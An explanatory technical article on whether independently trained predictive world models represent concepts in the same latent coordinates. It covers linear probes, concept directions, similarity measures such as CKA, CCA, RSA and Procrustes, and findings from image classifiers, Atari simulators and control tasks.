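# Do predictive world models learn concepts in the same coordinates? Comparing latent representations across models, training runs and versions

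## World models, latent spaces and what "the same coordinates" can mean

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions on it before they act. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, traces the subject back to him. The brief also distinguishes world models from language models, which predict what comes next in a text rather than what happens if someone moves an object or opens a door.

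Most current world models hold lists of numbers, with no entry for "object" or "door". Two copies of a model trained separately can hold quite different lists and still predict equally well. A method for finding an object's position in one copy may therefore give a wrong answer in the other, which is a problem for a verifier (a person, program or other agent that checks a claim about a model's internal state).

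### A robot, a ball and a table

A robot's camera points at a table with a ball on it. One colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, few of which help predict where the ball will be a moment later. An encoder, usually a neural network and written f here, turns the frame x into an internal vector z = f(x). This vector is the latent, and the latent space is the set of all values it could take. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models on different views of the same scenes, using latents of 384 numbers. Latents can be far larger, as in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), whose video model produces feature maps of 16 × 16 × 1,408, or about 360,000 numbers.

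The second part is the predictor, p. It takes the current latent and, in a robot, the next action (such as a push to the left), and predicts the next frame's latent. The arm then moves, the camera records the next frame x′, and the encoder computes f(x′). The error is the difference between the predicted latent and f(x′), and training reduces it over many such pairs. Many models also keep a memory of earlier frames, because a single frame does not show whether the ball is rolling.

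After training, the predictor can take its own output as input and predict several steps ahead without anything touching the ball. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls such an imagined sequence a "rollout" and uses "trajectory" only for a real one. Robots can plan with rollouts. The system in *RoboJEPA* (2026) scores candidate action sequences by how close their predicted latents come to the latent of a goal image, such as a picture of the ball at the table's left edge. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

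### Pixels, tokens or latents

World models differ in what training requires them to get right. The 2018 model of David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber and the later Dreamer family both predict the next latent, but they also have a decoder that turns latents back into images, and training penalises poor reconstructions. Oh describes this as a way to ground the latents in observable experience. IRIS, one of the systems in the survey *World Models* (2026), converts each frame into discrete tokens and then uses a transformer to predict the next token, much as a language model does with words.

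A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts latents and needs no decoder. Its error is the gap between the predicted and actual latent, as in the ball example. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that a model that must reproduce pixels uses capacity on texture and lighting, whereas a JEPA can discard what it cannot predict in latent space. However, Huang (2026) notes in *SJEPA* that irrelevant detail may well stay in the latent if it is predictable. A random flicker of the lamp may drop out, but the grain of the table may remain because it is the same in every frame.

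The design has two drawbacks. The first is that the encoder can collapse, mapping every frame to the same vector, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Designers prevent this by adding a constraint that keeps the latents spread out. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which trains a 15-million-parameter JEPA directly from pixels, focuses largely on preventing collapse with a simple and stable objective. The second drawback is that the model's predictions are harder to check. A model with a decoder can draw the ball where it predicts the ball will be. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that a JEPA produces no such picture to inspect, and *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) also lists the lack of readable output as the drawback of the approach. Anyone who wants to know where a JEPA represents the ball has to work it out from the latent vectors.

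### Probes and concept directions

The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates, q(z) = aᵀz, whose weights *a* are fitted so that the sum matches a known property. To probe for the ball's position, an experimenter would measure it in a few thousand frames, compute the latents, fit the weights on most of the frames and test them on the rest. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, regard every such test as an implicit check on whether the model represents the world's variables linearly, which connects probing to a property they call linear identifiability.

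A concept direction is a direction in latent space along which a nameable property varies. If v is the direction for "further right", then adding a small multiple of v to a scene's latent gives roughly the latent of the same scene with the ball slightly further right. We use the probe to read the property and the concept direction to change it, and the two vectors can differ, as an example below shows.

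Both are specific to one latent space. A probe's weights refer to coordinate 1, coordinate 2 and so on, and the prediction error does not determine what coordinate 1 stands for.

### Why training leaves the coordinates free

Suppose a run has reached zero error, so that p(f(x)) = f(x′) for every frame x and next frame x′. Any invertible matrix A then gives a second model with zero error, whose encoder is Af and whose predictor is A p(A⁻¹·). Given frame x, the new encoder produces Af(x). The new predictor undoes A to recover f(x), applies p to get f(x′), and applies A to get Af(x′), which is the latent that the new encoder assigns to the next frame. The argument is the same if the predictor also takes an action. Zhang and colleagues give this proof for JEPAs.

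In practice, training doesn't reach zero error, and the same authors give a bound for that case. The new model's squared error lies between σ²min and σ²max times the old model's, where σmin and σmax are the smallest and largest factors by which A stretches a vector. For a rotation, both factors are 1, so the error doesn't change. Shrinking all latents tenfold divides the squared error by a hundred without improving any prediction, which is another reason for the constraints against collapse. Such constraints can rule out shrinking and stretching but still allow rotation. LeJEPA, the JEPA variant that Klindt and colleagues study, pushes its latents towards a round Gaussian cloud. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) compares that cloud to a ball, which looks the same however it is rotated.

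Other models have the same freedom, and it extends to nonlinear functions. *Olaf-World* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that infers a latent action from two successive frames and predicts the second frame through a decoder. Any one-to-one recoding of the latents leaves the loss unchanged, even if it differs from scene to scene, as long as the decoder reverses it. In a JEPA with zero error, any invertible function can also replace A. Huang found this freedom in practice in one experiment, where the learned coordinates did not stay aligned with the original state variables, even after allowing for a linear map and a shift.

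The argument shows that two perfect runs can differ by a linear map, but not that any two perfect runs must differ only in that way. Run B's latents might be related to run A's by a nonlinear map, or they might include the grain of the table where run A's leave it out. Zhang and colleagues say that their theory does not guarantee a linear map between all optimal solutions. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026), which concerns models of motion, makes the same reservation about reordered and sign-flipped coordinates. The training objective permits those changes, but this does not prove that learned models differ only by them, or that a given architecture can produce them all. To find out how two actual runs differ, an experimenter has to show both models the same situations, called paired states, and compare the latents.

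### A rotation, worked through

Suppose the latent has two coordinates. The ball lies 3 cm to the right of the table's centre and 4 cm beyond it, and run A represents this state as (3, 4). Run B has learned the same representation rotated by a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so it represents the same state as (−4, 3).

The probe (1, 0) picks out the first coordinate. In run A it gives 3, which is correct. Copied into run B, it gives −4, which is wrong but looks plausible because a position 4 cm to the left of centre is possible.

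Every distance is still the same in both runs. If the ball moves to the point that run A represents as (3, 0), run B represents it as (0, 3), and the new position is 4 units from the old one in both runs. A similarity score computed only from distances would therefore show perfect agreement, even though the same probe gives answers 7 cm apart on the two models.

Rotating the probe along with the space fixes this. The quarter turn sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the rotated probe gives 3 in run B. But we first have to find the turn. With two coordinates and no noise, two paired states determine a linear map, provided their latents do not lie on one line through the origin. With 384 coordinates, it takes at least 384 paired states, and the matrix that relates the two runs has about 147,000 entries.

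### Levels of sameness

"The same coordinates" can therefore mean several things, and the table lists them from strictest to loosest. Its last column assumes a verifier who has a working probe for run A and wants to use it on run B.

| Level | How run B's latents relate to run A's | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identical axes | z_B = z_A | Use the probe unchanged |
| Same axes up to order and sign | The same coordinates, reordered, some multiplied by −1 | Match up the coordinates, then use the probe and any rule about a single coordinate |
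| Rotation (or reflection) | z_B = Qz_A, with all lengths kept | Rotate the probe; compare distances and angles directly |
| Any invertible linear map | z_B = Wz_A | Convert the probe with W; distances and angles no longer carry over |
| Smooth nonlinear map | z_B = G(z_A) | Learn a nonlinear translator; the converted probe is in general no longer a weighted sum |
| Shared neighbourhoods only | The same states lie close together | Look up similar states and borrow their labels |

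Two latent spaces that differ by a rotation or a linear map can also differ by a shift of the origin or a uniform change of scale. The shift and the scale change are simple to correct once paired states are available.

A verifier can work with single coordinates at the second level but no longer at the third. Zheng and colleagues define the second level as each learned coordinate equalling one true variable of the world, apart from order and sign. Under a typical rotation, each coordinate mixes several of these variables. Their example is a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left and leave a nearby knife where it is. If one coordinate mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can move the knife as well. Two models that both meet this definition also match each other up to order and sign, but two runs could match each other without meeting it, if both mix cup and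 knife in the same way. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods, add that treating rotated spaces as equivalent makes no sense where the axes already have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should ignore linear maps other than rotation and uniform scaling. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that it should ignore only those two and register the rest. Klabunde and colleagues report the opposing argument, that a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo any invertible linear map without altering the network's behaviour. Which view suits a verifier depends on the task. Suppose run B represents run A's (x, y) as (x + y, y), so that the ball's latent (3, 4) becomes (7, 4). The converted probe, (1,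 −1), still gives the correct value, 7 − 4 = 3. The direction for "further right" is still (1, 0), however, so it no longer matches the probe. Distances also change. In run A, (0, 4) is closer to the origin than (5, 0), at 4 units against 5. In run B, the first becomes (4, 4), about 5.7 units away, while the second stays at 5. A verifier could therefore still read the ball's position, but an alarm that goes off when a latent lies too far from familiar ones would need a new threshold, and perhaps a new measure of distance.

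If the map between two runs is nonlinear, a concept with a single direction in one run can have a direction that varies by position in the other. If run B sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), a ball that moves steadily to the right follows a parabola in run B's latent space, and "further right" points a different way at each position. Training can cause such bending. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) considers an arm with two joints. Each joint returns to its starting angle after a full turn, so the possible poses form the surface of a ring. The paper argues that a training target of the wrong shape can force the encoder to distort that space. A verifier can still translate between two bent spaces, but only in the regions that the paired states cover.

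Shared neighbourhoods are the loosest level because they let the verifier do the least. They do not follow from the levels above, since the linear map in the last example changed which state was nearer to the origin. With shared neighbourhoods, the verifier can take a frame, find its nearest neighbours in run B, and check where the ball was in those. If the ball was near the left edge in nine out of ten, it is probably near the left edge in this frame too. This gives a rough position, but no formula for reading it more precisely and no direction along which to change it.

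## Measuring similarity, and what repeated runs of image networks showed

To compare two runs, the experimenter records both models' latents for the same n situations in two tables, X for run A and Y for run B. Each row is a situation and each column a coordinate, so row 5 of X and row 5 of Y describe the same frame. For most methods, the experimenter also subtracts each column's mean, which removes any shift of the origin.

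The methods compare the two tables differently and can give very different scores for the same pair of runs. Researchers took most of them from statistics and neuroscience and tested them on image classifiers trained several times from different seeds.

### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, but a point in a brain scan doesn't obviously correspond to any particular unit in a model. RSA avoids this problem by comparing distances. For each system, the experimenter computes the distance between the responses to every pair of situations and puts the results in a table. According to Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, this table shows which distinctions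 the system emphasises and which it plays down. The experimenter then correlates the two systems' tables, often by rank. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare brain activity with the layers of a neural network.

Suppose run A represents three states as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The distances between them are 1, 2 and 2.24. Run B stretches the first axis fourfold, so the second state becomes (4, 0) and the distances become 4, 2 and 4.47. Run A's distances rank 1, 2, 3 by size, and run B's rank 2, 1, 3. For m distances with rank differences d, Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The score is 0.5 even though a linear map turns run A into run B exactly. A rotation would have kept all three distances the same and scored 1.

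The result also depends on the type of correlation and the type of distance. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the same six distances is −0.16. Rotation does not change the straight-line distance used in the example, but neuroscientists more often use correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two latents' coordinates. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* that a rotation can change this distance, so the form of RSA that most neuroscientists use is only "largely" unaffected by rotation.

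### Comparing directions

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds directions that two runs share. It chooses a weighted sum of run A's coordinates and a weighted sum of run B's so that the two correlate as strongly as possible across the n situations. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower table has no directions left. A common summary of the resulting correlations, ρ₁ to ρₚ, is their mean square, (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p. An invertible linear map changes the weights but not the correlations, so CCA gives 1 in the stretched example.

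CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the direction with the most. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces this problem by dropping the lowest-variance directions before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA reduces it by giving more weight to the directions that account for more of the latent.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) weights every direction by its variance in both runs. Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google Brain proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Its linear form is

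CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The numerator is large when coordinates of run A and run B rise and fall together, and the denominator ensures that a run scores 1 against itself. An experimenter can get the same number by comparing the runs' tables of dot products between situations, which makes CKA a close relative of RSA. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a proof that the two are equivalent under certain conditions, if RSA uses a whitened distance table. In the stretched example, CKA is 0.64.

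### Translating one run into the other

Another approach fits a map from one run to the other and measures the error. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², which is Q = UVᵀ, where XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. Experimenters can also allow a single scale factor. In the example, the best rotation and scale together account for 73% of run B's variance. The rest is due to the uneven stretch, which no rotation can reproduce.

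Linear regression allows any matrix W. The least-squares solution is W = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) turns this fit into a similarity score:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖².

A matrix with thousands of entries can fit noise, so a careful experimenter fits W on some of the situations and computes R² on the others. This held-out R² is negative if the map does worse than always guessing the mean.

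Regression is asymmetric. If run A's latent encodes the grain of the table and run B's does not, regression may predict all of run B's latent from run A's, but it cannot predict all of run A's from run B's. A verifier who wants to use run A's probe on run B needs the map from B to A, because the probe was trained on run A's coordinates. Procrustes and regression both produce such a map along with a similarity score, whereas RSA and CKA produce only the score.

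### Neighbours and stitching

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures whether the same states lie close together in both runs, regardless of the exact distances. For each state, the experimenter lists its k nearest neighbours in each run, computes the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, and then averages these shares over all states. In the example with k = 1, the state at the origin has a different nearest neighbour in each run, while the other two states keep theirs, so the overlap is 2/3.

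Two runs can give an image the same neighbours but place them at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each shared neighbour by exp(−|log d_A − log d_B|/τ), where d_A and d_B are its distances in the two runs after rescaling. If one distance is twice the other, the weight is 0.5 at τ = 1 and practically zero at τ = 0.01. Lowering τ shows how much of the overlap remains when the distances must also match.

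Stitching tests whether one network can use another's latents. The experimenter joins the early layers of run A to the late layers of run B through a small adapter, often a single matrix, and trains only the adapter. The score is the stitched network's performance on the task compared with run B's. In a world model, run A's encoder could feed run B's predictor. Success would mean that run A's latents contain the information that predictor needs, in a form the adapter can convert. However, the adapter can ignore anything run B's late layers do not use. If those layers are used only for pushing the ball, good performance is no evidence that the knife's position carried over.

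The table shows which changes to a run leave each score the same, together with the scores for the stretched example.

| Method | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distance, rank correlation) | Same | Same | Can change | 0.5 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | Same | Same | Same | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change | 0.64 |
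| Orthogonal Procrustes with a scale factor | Same | Same | Can change | 0.73 |
| Linear regression R² | Same | Same | Same if it acts on the predicting run, can change if it acts on the predicted run | 1 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) | Same | Same | Can change | 0.67 |
| Stitching with a linear adapter | Same | Same | Same | Needs trained networks |

CCA and regression would have given perfect scores of 1 whatever run B had learned, because a linear map and a shift can take any three states that do not lie on one line to any other three. An experimenter would need a fourth state to test the map.

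### Networks that differ only in their seed

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether single units match across training runs. If they did, the runs would share the same axes, though possibly in a different order. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their initial weights and had almost identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

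In the first layer, 17% of the units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The threshold is lenient, since two units that correlate at 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. By this test, a rule about a single unit would usually fail in another run, at least from the third layer on.

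One possible reason is that networks divide the same information among different numbers of units. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six units to represent human faces and another that uses five. They tested this by fitting a linear map between networks, with a penalty on the number of units it used, and compared the map to the "stitching layer" that Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi had described. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units in one network was enough to predict a unit in the other reasonably well, and in the second layer the average was 2.5. They concluded that runs share small subspaces but not the individual axes within them.

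Even the unrestricted map did badly in the deeper layers. In the fourth, its error was 0.478, compared with 0.488 under a penalty strong enough to remove most of the map. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the map had trained poorly.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tested the similarity scores themselves. If two networks have the same architecture, the layer most similar to layer 4 of one should be layer 4 of the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, and counted how often each score was highest for the right layer. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time. On transformers, all the scores did better than chance and the gaps between them were small. *Deconfounded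 Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) later reported the same layer-by-layer match for five ResNet-18 networks, with CKA and with a corrected version of it.

To pass this test, CKA only has to score the right layer above the others, so a score of 0.6 is enough if every other layer scores 0.5. The test therefore shows that CKA detects something consistent between runs, but not how much of each latent the runs share. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* comes closer to measuring that in another analysis, which found that the two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions in the last pooling layer, which has 64 units. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so most of what the networks had in common there may be what the task forced them to learn.

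Mehrer and colleagues applied RSA to the same kind of network. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer network, All-CNN-C, on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. All ten reached accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. They showed each copy 1,000 test images, which gave 499,500 distances per layer, then correlated these distances between each pair of copies and squared the result to get their shared variance. Shared variance was high in the first layers but fell to 44% in the last. In a second architecture, it fell to 71%. Across ten copies of AlexNet, it fell to 62% in one of the late layers and recovered to 84% in the layer before the output.

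The size of the drop depends partly on the measure. With straight-line distance, All-CNN-C's last layer shared 74% of its variance instead of 44%, but agreement fell with depth under every distance Mehrer and colleagues tried. Changing the seed had about as large an effect as training on entirely different images from the same categories.

When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each category and compared only the ten averages, the copies shared 88% of the variance. They therefore placed categories such as cats and ships at similar relative distances, but arranged the individual images within each category differently. Agreement between them was high after the first pass through the training data and declined as accuracy rose. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the shared variance in the last layer from 44% to about 65% at its best setting.

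A classifier only has to put every photograph of a ship on the right side of a boundary, and two copies can do this while arranging the ships differently. Training a model to predict the next frame gives it more pressure to encode where the ship is in the picture, so the result may not carry over to world models. The result does show that equal performance on a task is not evidence of equal latents.

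Other image networks have learned more similar representations across runs. *Visual perception of liquids* (2020) reports on 100 copies of one network, trained with different initial weights and orders of training data. Their representations were very similar by CKA, with a score just below 1 in the first layer.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces a more recent method that compares models one concept at a time. It cuts images into patches and factorises one model's responses to them into ten concepts per class, such as a blue jay's tail. It then fits a sparse linear map that uses the other model's latents to predict how strongly each concept is present, and correlates the predictions with the true values on new images. The average correlation was 0.89 between two models that started from the same pretrained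 network, DINO, and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning on bird photographs. It was 0.80 between DINO and MAE, a network pretrained by a different method, with either seed.

The 0.89 comes from two models that inherited the same pretrained weights, so it applies to a developer who fine-tunes one base model twice, not to independent runs. Kondapaneni and colleagues also trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch with different seeds and found their concepts highly similar. That is a better parallel to independent runs, although these networks classified only about a third of the birds correctly.

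### Outliers, large directions and small samples

Suppose two runs have a single coordinate each. For four frames, run A gives −1, 1, −1, 1 and run B gives −1, −1, 1, 1. With only one coordinate, CKA equals the squared correlation, which is 0 here. A fifth frame, in which the camera glitches and both runs give 10, raises CKA to 0.91. The R² of a regression fitted to the five frames is also 0.91. Even the rank correlation of the distances between frames rises, from −0.5 to 0.71, because the glitched frame is far from all the others in both runs. An experimenter should therefore check whether a score stays high without the most extreme states.

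High-variance directions can have the same effect without any faulty frames. Suppose 90% of the variance in each run lies along one direction, which represents the lighting identically in both runs. The other 10% lies along a second direction, which represents the ball's position in run A and something unrelated in run B. CKA is then 0.99 and regression R² is 0.90, even though run B does not represent the ball's position. CCA gives 0.5 because it weights both directions equally. Li and colleagues guarded against this by rescaling every channel to the same variance before fitting their maps, because otherwise, they explain, the most active channels would dominate the fit.

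However, CCA's rescaling gives every direction equal weight, so a hundred directions of noise can outweigh ten that matter. Kornblith and colleagues defend giving large directions more weight, because networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on them, and distances that depend on them have proved useful in other tasks. This disagreement is hard to settle in general, because whether a small direction carries noise or the ball's position depends on the model.

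The third distortion comes from having too few states. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that a score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent coordinates as there are states. With 384 coordinates and 300 states, CCA would normally be 1 for any two runs. More states help, but slowly. If the 384 coordinates of both runs were independent noise, 1,000 states would still give about 0.38 for CCA and for a fitted R², and about 0.28 for CKA. Held-out R² would be zero or negative, which is the main reason to prefer it. For the other scores, an experimenter can shuffle the rows of one table to measure how high the scores would be by chance. Correcting for this has changed the findings on large models.

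### Why a high score does not guarantee a readable concept

Kondapaneni and colleagues built a case in which they knew which concept one network lacked. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square pasted in. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a duck, so it helped to identify that species. In the second's, it appeared at random on half of all pictures, so it didn't help to identify any bird. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. The second network's latents predicted the first's concepts for the eider's black-and-white plumage and the water behind it very well, but they hardly predicted the first's pink-square concept at all, with a correlation near zero, a gap that an average over all concepts would have hidden.

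Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether a missing concept affects what a model does. They replaced one concept's values in a model with values predicted from the other model and checked whether the first model's outputs changed. Poor predictions had almost no effect when the concept mattered little to a decision, but for important concepts, the outputs shifted more as the predictions got worse. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) trained 20 ResNet-18 networks from different seeds and scored each of 36,596 dimensions separately by how well the other networks could predict it.

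A verifier with a working probe should test the translation more directly, by translating run B's latents for new states, applying the probe and comparing its readings with the ball's measured position. Let *a* be the probe's weights in run A, and let *e* be the difference between run A's latent and the latent translated from run B. Translation shifts the probe's reading by *a*ᵀ*e*, on top of any error the probe already made in run A. A small average *e* does not guarantee a small *a*ᵀ*e*, because the remaining error may lie exactly along the probe's direction, as in the lighting example.

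## Simulators of games and control tasks: which concepts can be read from one model

A verifier who wants to transfer a probe from run A to run B first needs a probe that works on run A. Games and simple physical systems are good settings for finding one, because their simulators give the true position of every object.

### Ball, paddle and score in two Atari simulators

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS, the token-predicting transformer, represents each 64 × 64 frame as a 4 × 4 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 512. DIAMOND, a diffusion model, starts from noise and removes it to produce the next frame. Its network narrows to a bottleneck and widens again, with side connections that carry detail past the bottleneck.

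Zhang took 10,000 frames per game and read the true positions and scores from the console's memory. Zhang then fitted a linear probe and a small neural probe at every layer. If the neural probe does much better, the layer encodes the property, but not along a single direction. The table gives the held-out R² for Breakout at each model's best layer.

| Representation and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
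|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, neural | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, neural | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle and score columns are weak evidence of what the models learned, since probes do just as well on the raw pixels. The ball's horizontal position is a better test. Linear probes recover it far more accurately from both models than from the pixels, although an R² of 0.85 still leaves a typical error of about 39% of the position's standard deviation. In Pong, which has no bricks, the linear probes reached 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND.

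In IRIS, most of this comes from the part that compresses single frames. A linear probe on that part's output reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and the transformer added 0.02. In DIAMOND, the layer matters much more. The linear score peaked at the bottleneck, and in one later layer it fell to −0.27 while the neural probe reached 0.91. That layer contains the ball's position but has no usable direction for it. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95, so whether a concept has a usable direction can depend on the game, even with the same architecture.

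Similar scores for IRIS and DIAMOND do not mean that their ball directions correspond. IRIS's transformer uses vectors of 256 numbers and DIAMOND uses feature maps with 64 channels, so their coordinates cannot be compared directly. Zhang fitted each probe separately and did not fit a map between the models. The error margins measure variation across splits of the frames, not across training runs.

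### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. To test for this, Zhang added multiples of a probe's normalised weights to the vectors in one of IRIS's middle layers and used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses the directions these probes found.

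The correlation is weak support for that, because a random direction might have given one as high, and Zhang does not report a random direction for comparison. For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift along any direction that affects the output, and the whole numbers from 0 to 10 correlate with their squares at 0.96. The size of the effect is more informative. At α = 40, a shift along the paddle direction gave a divergence of 0.033, about 16 times the 0.002 for the ball direction.

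*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. An edit should start the intended trajectory, and the result should differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target. In Breakout, a shift towards "ball further right" would have to produce later frames with the ball further right and the paddle where it was.

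Zhang also looked at IRIS's 40 attention heads, which set how much each token contributes to the next layer. The four most selective heads concentrated on different parts of the screen. Zhang then replaced one token at a time with zeros, an average or a random code. The ranking of the tokens was almost the same with all three replacements, and the token covering the score and bricks came first. Replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. These results show which parts of the screen are important, but they don't identify the direction that represents the ball.

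### How the training target decides what can be read

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied physical properties that cannot be seen in any single frame. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They first trained a network to estimate each property directly from the observations, to see how much could be recovered. They then trained JEPA models with different inputs and prediction targets, using three seeds for each configuration.

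Stiffness barely changes how an object moves, but it changes the force on the finger. The linear R² for stiffness was −0.01 in a model that received touch readings but didn't predict them, 0.43 in one that predicted touch without receiving it, and 0.50 in one that did both, compared with 0.78 for the direct estimate. Tan and colleagues explain that encoding a property reduces the training error only if the property changes the expected value of something the model predicts.

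The object's position was also easier to read from models that predicted further ahead. Under strong regularisation, a linear probe for position had an R² of 0.05 on a model that predicted only the next step, and 0.90 on a model that also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead. Under weaker regularisation, the two scores were 0.85 and 0.99. No linear alignment map could make another model's linear position probe work on the model that scored 0.05, because the map and the probe together would still be a linear probe on that model.

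The tests on real robot data show why a probe needs an untrained network for comparison. A probe for the current force scored 0.91 on an untrained encoder that received force readings, because the information passed through it. Training the network to predict only visual latents reduced the score to −0.16. When force was also a prediction target, the score was 0.88.

Drag was easier to read from a model that used it wrongly than from one that used it almost correctly, so a verifier who checked only the probe would have preferred the wrong model. In the first model, the linear probe scored only 0.12 on windows dominated by contact. It did better when the object was gliding freely, and there the model's forecast glides shortened with drag at close to the true rate (a ratio of 1.04, where 1 is correct). Tan and colleagues then gave another model extra training targets that made drag almost perfectly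 readable on the same glides, but this model forecast that objects with more drag would glide further.

### Faithful dynamics and high reward

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what it would take for a latent model to follow its environment. Let f be the true transition from state s under action a, and let r(s) be the latent that the encoder assigns to what the camera shows of s. If f̂ is the predictor, the model is faithful when

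f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action,

and when r gives no two states the same latent. The first condition is called equivariance. For the ball on the table, it requires that pushing the real ball and encoding the result gives the same latent as encoding the ball first and letting the predictor apply the push. The second condition rules out collapse.

Two faithful models can still use different coordinates. If runs A and B are both faithful to the same environment, the function G = r_B ∘ r_A⁻¹ maps every latent that A can reach to B's latent for the same state, and the mapping stays correct as both predictors run forward. G is therefore an exact translator, but the definition of faithfulness doesn't require it to be linear.

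To measure equivariance, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC). They give the predictor an episode's first latent and its recorded actions, let it run for H steps on its own output, and compute

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H),

where z_H is the latent encoded from the real observations and ẑ_H is the predicted one. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. A collapsed model can also be easy to predict, so they check separately whether probes can recover the state.

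The experiment used three models on three simple control tasks, with four seeds per condition. DreamerV3 has a decoder and a latent that combines a recurrent state with discrete variables (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). TD-MPC2 has no decoder and learns partly from reward. LeWorldModel, the small JEPA, learns without reward and plans afterwards. The table shows four conditions on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright.

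| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, one image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned nearly the same reward with a 30-step LRC of 5% as with one of 83%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on reward allows task-specific shortcuts, or that the networks that choose and value actions hold predictive information that compensates for the predictor's errors. LeWorldModel plans with its rollouts and has no such networks to compensate for errors. Its 30-step LRC of 94.4% was still not enough to swing the pole up, because the swing takes longer than 30 steps.

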